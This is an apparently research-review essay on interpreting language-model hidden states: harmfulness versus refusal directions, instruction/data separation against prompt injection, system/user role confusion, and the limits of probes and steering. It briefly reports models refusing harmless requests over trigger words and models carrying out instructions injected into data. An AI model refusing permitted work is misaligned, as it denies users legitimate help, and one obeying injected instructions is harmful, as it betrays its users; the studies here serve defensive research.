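When a model has been trained to refuse harmful requests, a boundary between harmful and harmless prompts could also be a boundary between prompts it refuses and prompts it accepts. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. They used Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct.

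The study compared the last token of the user's request with the last token of the chat template that follows it. The closing template tokens contain no information about the request, but leaving them out reduced the refusal rate for harmful requests from 100% to 85% in Llama-2, from 96% to 59% in Llama-3, and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2.

At each position and layer, the researchers averaged the hidden states of correctly refused harmful requests and of correctly accepted harmless ones. They then scored each mistaken case $h$ by which average it resembled more:

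$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

A positive score puts $h$ in the cluster of refused harmful requests. At the end of the request, the mistaken cases mostly grouped by harmfulness, with harmless requests falling in the harmless cluster even when the model refused them. At the end of the template, they grouped by refusal instead, from early layers in Llama-3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama-2.

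The refused harmless requests provide a control that most studies of harmful prompts lack. They come from a dataset of safe requests that models tend to refuse, often because of a dangerous-sounding word, as in a question about how to "kill the lights". These requests fall in the harmful cluster only at the end of the template, whereas they should fall there at both positions if trigger words alone determined the clusters.

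The control is incomplete because the harmful and harmless requests still come from different datasets. The last token of the request also varies from prompt to prompt, unlike the last token of the template, so differences in final words or punctuation could contribute to the clusters at the end of the request.

An intervention gives stronger evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate properties. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the average difference at the end of the request, and a refusal direction from the average difference at the end of the template. Their average cosine similarity in Llama-2 was only about 0.1. Adding either direction to the hidden states of harmless requests could make a model refuse, although the harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama-2 and Qwen2.

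To distinguish the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. A stronger signal of harm should produce "Certainly", while a stronger tendency to refuse should produce "No". For harmless requests in Qwen2, the harmfulness direction changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", but the refusal direction generally left them at "No". The other models gave similar results. Both interventions used the same prompts, so differences in length, vocabulary or source cannot explain the different effects.

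Harmfulness may not correspond to a single direction. The harmfulness directions differed more between categories of risk than the refusal directions did, so the direction for all harmful requests is partly an average over different kinds of harm.

### Instructions and data

Software often gives a language model an instruction together with data to process, such as a request to summarise an email followed by the email. The email may contain sentences that look like instructions, which the model should treat as part of the text. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) introduced a score for this ability. The test places an unrelated instruction either among the instructions or in the data, and a model scores well if it follows that instruction only when it appears among the instructions. None of the nine models tested had a dedicated mechanism for separating instructions from data,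 and putting instructions in the system prompt and data in the user's message was not enough to keep them apart.

A standard transformer gives a token the same embedding in both places, so any difference has to come from context. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, changed the architecture to provide a difference from the start. Their method leaves the embeddings of instruction tokens unchanged but rotates those of data tokens by 90 degrees. It splits the coordinates into pairs and applies

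$$(x_1, x_2) \to (-x_2, x_1)$$

to each pair. Since $x_1(-x_2) + x_2x_1 = 0$, the two embeddings of a token are always perpendicular. The software has to tell the model which tokens are data.

Zverev and colleagues compared this rotation design with two others in six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. One was a standard architecture with special tokens around the instructions and the data, plus a prompt explaining which was which. The other, ISE, adds a learned vector to every data embedding. They fine-tuned all three versions of each model on the same 51,800 examples of ordinary instruction-following. Rotation raised the separation score by 12 to 44 percentage points over the standard version, while ISE did not consistently improve it.

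They also trained a linear probe at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B to tell whether a hidden state belonged to an instruction token or a data token. They designed the test prompts so that the words alone would not reveal the answer. In the standard version, the probe became reliable only after several layers. With rotation, the probe was 100% accurate at the embeddings and remained the most accurate in later layers. With the added vector, its accuracy also started at 100% but later fell to about that of the standard version.

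Perfect separation at the embeddings is therefore not enough to improve the separation score. Adding a vector almost guarantees perfect separation, since a flat boundary can separate two copies of a cloud if the shift between them is large enough. Rotation does not guarantee it, because a cloud spread evenly around the origin would occupy the same region after being rotated. The perfect separation with rotation therefore suggests that the embeddings are unevenly spread, as they are when they share a common direction.

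To see how models represent an instruction hidden in data, the researchers trained another linear classifier to tell instructions from other text. In the standard version, it classified 39% of the tokens in such instructions as instruction-like, compared with 12% of data tokens overall. In the rotated version, these shares were 15% and 5%. However, the classifier for the rotated version learned from data examples with rotated embeddings, so it may partly detect the rotation itself, which makes the two versions harder to compare.

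Their intervention avoids this problem by changing only the embeddings. They took the model fine-tuned with rotation and gave the tokens of the inserted instruction their unrotated embeddings. The model then carried out the instruction almost twice as often. Vocabulary, length, source and template were the same in both runs, so the embeddings must have caused the difference.

### System and user text

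Developers also want models to treat the system prompt differently from the user's message, but training may teach a model to rely on cues other than the template's markers. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) found that fine-tuned models used task type and how close a token was to the beginning of the text. When the researchers changed the training data so that task type no longer helped, a model learned to treat earlier tokens as system text and later tokens as user text. It could seem to distinguish the roles as long as the system prompt came first.

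To compare hidden states across roles while keeping the text the same, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) places identical passages of web text inside the markers for five roles: system, user, assistant, the model's own reasoning, and tool output. A probe trained on these hidden states can't use vocabulary or source to tell the roles apart, but the markers are then the only cue it can learn from.

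The trained probes' results on other text also depended on that text's style and position. Text that resembled the usual content of one role could have hidden states typical of that role even inside another role's markers. So a model can have separate regions for system and user text and still place a particular passage in the wrong one.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) trained similar probes on 630 documents in a Qwen model and a Gemma model. The researchers measured how strongly text from an untrusted source resembled system text at layer 20 of Qwen and layer 16 of Gemma. As a control, they used benign text in matching templates, so the format alone could not produce a high score. The AUROCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.82, well short of the near-perfect separation in many other studies. The researchers call this analysis exploratory. They caution that comparing these scores with earlier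 ones cannot isolate the effect of matching the templates, because the exact settings of the earlier probe are unavailable.

### Prompts that assign an identity

Castillo, Torres Yévenes and Lanas (2026), in *From Direction to Magnitude*, tested whether a system prompt that assigns the model an identity changes the path of its hidden states as it writes. Their study is a working draft, and some of its results are close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, so its conclusions are provisional.

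They compared an identity prompt with a generic assistant prompt of the same length and with a 26-token baseline. The four models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-4-E4B, a version of Qwen-7B trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each path, they connected every hidden state to its nearest neighbours and calculated the Ollivier–Ricci curvature of each connection. For connected points $x$ and $y$, this is

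$$\kappa(x,y) = 1 - \frac{W_1(m_x, m_y)}{d(x,y)}$$

where $d(x,y)$ is the distance between the points, and $m_x$ and $m_y$ spread equal weight over the neighbours of each. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the smallest average distance over which the weight must move to turn $m_x$ into $m_y$. Curvature is positive if the two neighbourhoods are closer together than the points themselves, and negative if they spread apart, as they may at a branch.

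Each prompt produces a distribution of curvature values, and a second Wasserstein distance measures how much two of these distributions differ. If every value under one prompt were 0.1 higher than under another, the distance would be 0.1. To estimate how often a distance as large as the observed one would arise by chance, Castillo and colleagues randomly reassigned whole paths to the prompts and measured the distance again.

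In the base version of Gemma, the separation was 0.034 (p = 0.002) with neighbours chosen by direction. In the instruction-tuned version, the p-value was 0.439 by direction and 0.042 by Euclidean distance, which also depends on the length of the hidden states. The paper concludes that tuning moved the trace of the identity prompt from the direction of the hidden states to their length. This change did not appear in the other two tuned models.

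The result for the base model is fairly strong, since its p-value would still be 0.04 after multiplying by 20 to correct for 20 tests. The result by Euclidean distance is much weaker. Correcting for only the two ways of choosing neighbours would raise its p-value from 0.042 to 0.084, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The study used five geometric measures and four models, so a complete correction could be stricter. Comparing 0.439 with 0.042 also does not test whether the two measures differ.

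The identity and generic prompts were matched in length, so length does not explain the difference between their paths. The prompts could still change the path indirectly, by leading the model to write different text. To check this, the researchers had the models process the same prescribed text after each prompt. They attribute only about 30% of the original difference in cosine similarity to the prompt itself. The prompts also differ in wording, and with a single identity prompt the researchers cannot distinguish the effect of having an identity from the effect of that particular wording. A better test would use several identity prompts, each paired with a generic prompt of the same length and similar vocabulary.

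## What geometry shows about what a model distinguishes

Suppose that a researcher runs the same texts under two instructions and finds that the two clouds of hidden states lie apart. It is tempting to conclude that the model distinguishes the instructions, meaning that it computes something different because they mean different things. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The clouds differ by more than chance.
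2. The difference depends on what the instructions mean, not only on how they are worded.
3. Later layers use the difference.
4. The difference holds for new wordings and new tasks.

All four must be true of the same difference. If one direction separates the clouds under every wording but a different one changes the answers, the model may not use the first, and the second may depend on a single word.

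### Ruling out chance

With fewer points than coordinates, a flat boundary can separate almost any labels, and a researcher who tries many layers and measures will find some separation by luck. The usual safeguard is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole analysis. If $b$ out of $B$ shuffles separate the points at least as well as the real labels do, then

$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}$$

*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) used the average of ten shuffles as a baseline for its probes. Ten shuffles are enough for a baseline but too few for a significance test, because the smallest $p$-value they can give is 1/11, or about 0.09.

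The result also depends on what the researcher shuffles. Suppose that 10,000 prompts come from 20 templates, ten for each of two instructions. Shuffling the labels of individual prompts breaks up the templates, so the real labels could separate the prompts better than every shuffle merely because templates differ. Shuffling the labels of whole templates avoids this problem and still allows 184,756 assignments. This test is impossible in a study with only one wording per instruction, because swapping the labels of its two templates leaves the separation unchanged.

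*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the same idea to token positions. It used probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. States from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.28 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 in Qwen2.5-7B.

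A related worry is that a probe may learn arbitrary labels by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. Their control task gives every word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, gives the resulting measure as

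$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

In a study of instructions, each template would get a random label. A probe that predicts these labels for new texts is recognising templates, and it may also be recognising templates when it predicts the real labels.

Low selectivity does not show that a property is absent, however, because the hidden states contain the identity of the word, which is what a probe needs to predict the random labels in the control task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe for parts of speech reached 74% accuracy on random labels, only about 20 points below its accuracy on the real ones, although other tests suggested that it was the most selective probe in the study.

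Passing these tests shows only that the two sets of prompts produce different clouds. This is a weak result for instructions, because two different texts nearly always produce different hidden states.

### Separating meaning from wording

A probe can succeed because of vocabulary differences alone. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe that reached its maximum score at every layer of Chameleon-7B, a text-and-image model, because the two tasks it had to tell apart used different words.

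Matched wording removes this cue. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) pairs the question of whether one thing causes another with the reverse question, so both prompts contain the same two terms. For instructions, a researcher could use four prompts with two meanings:

| | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning A | Translate the title and summarise the abstract | Summarise the abstract and translate the title |
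| Meaning B | Summarise the title and translate the abstract | Translate the abstract and summarise the title |

All four contain the same words. Neither the first verb nor the first noun reveals the meaning, because each occurs once with A and once with B. A probe can succeed only if the hidden states reflect which verb goes with which noun.

Even then, the phrase "translate the title" occurs only in prompts with meaning A. Two instructions with different meanings must differ somewhere in their text, so no design can remove every difference in wording. Researchers can check for this by training a simple classifier on short word sequences, as Wang and colleagues did for harmful requests, and testing both it and the probe on paraphrases that share few words with the training prompts. If only the probe still succeeds, the hidden states contain something beyond the matched features. It may remain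 unclear what that is, since tone or difficulty could also differ between the two meanings.

### A coordinate that nothing reads

Imagine a network whose hidden state has two parts, $h = (u, c)$. An early layer works out which of two instructions the prompt contains and sets $c$ to 1 or −1. In every later layer, all the weights that multiply $c$ are zero:

$$Wh = W_u u + 0 \cdot c$$

A probe on $c$ is right for every text and every paraphrase. The clouds differ by more than chance, the difference follows the meaning, and it holds for new wordings, so premises 1, 2 and 4 are true. But reversing the sign of $c$ never changes an answer. Rescaling hidden states by their length doesn't change this, because 1 and −1 contribute equally to the length. If $u$ contains no trace of the instruction, the network responds to both instructions in the same way.

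The clouds can also be arbitrarily far apart. If $c$ is 100 in one cloud and −100 in the other, and 100 other coordinates each have a variance of 1, the silhouette score is about 0.93, yet the network still ignores the difference.

A trained transformer is unlikely to contain such a pure case, but it may come close to one. Layers add to the residual stream and don't have to erase what earlier layers wrote, so information can stay there after the last component that uses it. A probe would still find that information in later layers, where no component uses it.

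The test for premise 3 is an intervention. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a method from Elazar and colleagues, who located a direction with a probe, removed it and measured how much the model's performance changed. For a direction $w$ of length 1, removal is

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

Removing a direction tests whether the model needs it, while patching tests whether the difference is enough to change the answer, as in Fan Cheng and Kriegeskorte's experiments at a single layer. Both tests can give misleading results. Removal may leave a copy of the information elsewhere or destroy unrelated information. Patching or steering may put the state in a region the model never normally reaches, as when a straight path leaves a curved manifold. Comparing the results with interventions of the same size on random directions helps to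 detect general damage.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, ran such tests on a task where the correct computation is known. They trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer on nested brackets such as "([{}])". Closing a bracket correctly requires finding the most recent one still open. Probes could recover the nesting depth at each position and the distance between brackets. Removing the directions for depth or distance had almost no effect on accuracy, whereas masking attention to the one correct opening bracket lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points. Masking a random position instead lowered it by about 1 point.

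The depth and distance directions aren't quite like the unread coordinate, because interventions on the attention head's queries and keys suggested that these directions help to select the bracket. The removal test shows that the model can work without them, but not that nothing reads them.

### The same dispute in neuroscience

Neuroscientists argued about decoding before researchers applied it to language models. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) criticises the "decoder's dictum", the view that being able to decode information from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information.

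The main argument for the dictum is that a neuron can compute something like a weighted sum of its inputs, so the next neuron could extract in one step any information that a linear classifier can. Kriegeskorte and Kievit even defined explicit representation in this way. On this view, linear decoding is a simplified model of how the brain decodes its own signals.

Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", because they exploit any difference between conditions, including differences that the brain does not use. One brain-scanning study decoded the direction of visual motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex, but with only 65% accuracy from an area specialised for motion.

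de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, make a similar point in terms of who receives a signal. Decoding treats the experimenter as the receiver, when the question is what the rest of the brain receives. In a patient known as DF, researchers can find an intact map of the visual field in the primary visual cortex, yet DF is severely impaired at judging how objects are placed relative to each other. In another study, three areas contained decodable information about an object's shape, but only in one did the decoder's mistakes tend to match the participant's.

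The case for linear decoding is better in transformers than in brains. de-Wit and colleagues note that the next visual area takes its input from small regions of the primary visual cortex, while a decoder may combine signals from all of it. In a transformer, attention and feed-forward updates both begin with linear maps that take every coordinate as input. The next layer can therefore use linearly decodable information if it has suitable weights, though the trained weights may not use it. Intervening is also far easier in a model than in a brain, so researchers have less reason to stop at decoding.

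### When the probe and the model use different features

A direction found by a probe may mix useful and useless parts. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model followed an instruction to answer factual questions incorrectly. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the hidden state at the last token in layer 20 into features. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how strongly small changes in each one affected the choice between "True" and "False".

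The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features, though chance would give fewer than one. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers. Removing an equal number that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The model still always answered "True" or "False", so the changes did not come from a general breakdown.

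Part of this contrast is built into the design, because the researchers chose the shared features for their influence on the answer. The gap also narrowed, to 12% against 8.5%, when they ranked the features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half. The probe's own score provides stronger evidence. The probe-only features shifted it about five times as much as the shared features did but changed fewer answers, so choosing features by the probe alone would have favored those with less influence on the answer.

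### Different directions with the same effect

An intervention that works does not identify the direction that the model uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain why. When a steering vector $v$ is small, the change in the scores of the next token is approximately $Jv$, where the matrix $J$ contains the derivatives of the scores with respect to the hidden state. If some vector $v_0$ satisfies $Jv_0 = 0$, then

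$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

and the two vectors $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect. The unread coordinate $c$ is an example of such a $v_0$. A steering vector could contain any amount of it without the outputs revealing this.

One study tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on five traits, including formality and politeness. For each trait, it computed one steering vector from average differences and another from the first principal component. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores of the texts they produced differed by no more than about a quarter of a standard deviation.

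These experiments are less convincing than the argument. Two vectors that hardly affect the text would also give similar scores. In another test, the researchers added random vectors of length 1 to the steering vector. If the steering vector has a length of 10, this barely changes its direction, leaving a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the original. The proof also has a gap, because $J$ changes with the prompt, so a vector with no effect on one prompt may affect another.

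The basic point holds despite these objections, and it limits what angles can show. For example, nearly perpendicular vectors can have the same effect, so the low cosine similarity between Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness and refusal directions would not by itself prove that the model treats the two differently. Their interventions are stronger evidence that it does.

### What a model can report

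One response is to look for directions by their effect on what the model says. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does this mainly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The method, called the Jacobian lens, averages derivatives over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

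This matrix estimates how a change to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final layer at the same and later positions. Combining it with the readout gives, for each vocabulary entry, a direction that tends to make the model output that entry at position $t$ or later.

In one experiment, the model received a passage in Spanish that never named its language, and one of several tasks. The researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" at the question's tokens. When asked to name the language, the model then answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect whether a French sentence had been inserted. The lens detected the word "Spanish" about equally often in all the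 tasks.

The model therefore used the same decodable information for some tasks and not for others. Premise 3 ("later layers use it") has to name a behaviour, because later layers may use the information to answer questions about an instruction but not to follow it. The experiment also shows that a model can act on a distinction using different representations from those it uses to report it. Asking a model which of two instructions it received is therefore an unreliable way to find out whether it follows them differently.

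The lens selects directions for their effect on words, so the link between these directions and speech partly follows from the method, as the researchers acknowledge. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, which excludes most instructions.

### New wordings and new tasks

A direction can pass every test described so far and still be specific to one phrase. To check for this, researchers can fit the direction without some of the wordings and tasks, then repeat both the probe and the intervention on the ones they left out.

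The number that counts is the number of wordings, however many texts the researcher runs under each. If $n$ randomly chosen wordings all pass, the failure rate among wordings in general could, with 95% confidence, still be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This is 45% for five wordings, 14% for 20 and 3% for 100. The formula assumes that the wordings are a random sample of those that matter, but paraphrases written by one researcher or one language model are probably more alike than real users' requests.

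A probe that works on one kind of new input may fail on another. The compliance probes of Heo and colleagues, for instance, worked on new tasks but not on new types of instruction. Such a failure is evidence against a direction shared across types, but the model may still distinguish the instructions with a different direction for each type.

When a single difference satisfies all four premises, the researcher can conclude that the model distinguishes the instructions across the range of wordings, tasks and behaviours tested. Someone who searches for a wording that breaks the distinction may still find one.

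### Why overlap does not show that a model fails to distinguish

The reverse inference is that a model treats two instructions alike if their clouds overlap. It fails in more ways than the forward inference, because the information that distinguishes the instructions may be somewhere that wasn't measured.

A distinction the model makes may lie in a direction with little variance, as in the two groups that were almost perfectly separable despite a silhouette of 0.0025. In a real example, researchers used the Jacobian lens to split the average representation of each concept into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The first part held only 6 to 7% of the variance. When they swapped that part for another concept's, at equal strength, the new concept appeared in the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

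Averages and flat boundaries can also miss information in a nonlinear form. For example, suppose a model answers yes or no to the instructions "Say whether this statement is true" and "Say whether this statement is false", both applied to the same statements, half of which are true. Let $a$ be 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". If the last token's hidden state contains only $a$, each instruction's cloud has half its points at 1 and half at −1. The clouds coincide, so the average difference between them is zero, even though every statement gets opposite answers under the two instructions. Comparing the two hidden states for each statement would reveal this.

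If the hidden state contains both $t$ and $a$, the first instruction puts its points at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the second at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No flat boundary can put more than three of these four locations on the correct side, even though the product $ta$ is 1 under the first instruction and −1 under the second. Similarly, researchers could not decode face identity from scans of a macaque brain area where single-neuron recordings show that it is strongly represented. Ritchie and colleagues cite this result to show that failing to decode information is poor evidence that it is absent.

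Finally, the information may be at another token or in another layer. For example, a model might receive "Translate into French" or "Translate into German", followed by a sentence and a fixed final token. If the final token attends only to the sentence up to layer 20, and the sentence's hidden states contain no trace of the instruction, then for every sentence the final token has the same hidden state under both instructions. The two last-token clouds are therefore identical in these layers, and no measure applied to them can reveal a difference. In layer 21, a head might attend to the word "French" or "German" and add this information to the final token's hidden state. The clouds then separate, and the model translates into the right language. The model can distinguish the instructions even though the clouds are identical up to layer 20, because the difference is still available at an earlier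 token.

The bracket models of Sharma and colleagues behave much like this. The researchers corrupted the input, then restored the correct hidden state at the closing bracket. This recovered none of the lost accuracy when done before the second layer's attention step, and all of it when done after.

A difference may also appear only after the model has begun to write. An instruction to end with a certain sentence need not affect the first word of the answer, since every new token can attend to the instruction again. A study that measures representations only at the end of the prompt could miss the difference.

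If the last token has the same final-layer hidden state under two instructions for a given text, the readout gives the same probabilities for the next token. The model then does not distinguish the instructions at that step. The two states must match for each text, and it is not enough for the clouds of states to coincide. This result covers only one token, so to show that a model fails to distinguish two instructions, a researcher has to compare complete answers to texts for which the instructions call for different answers.
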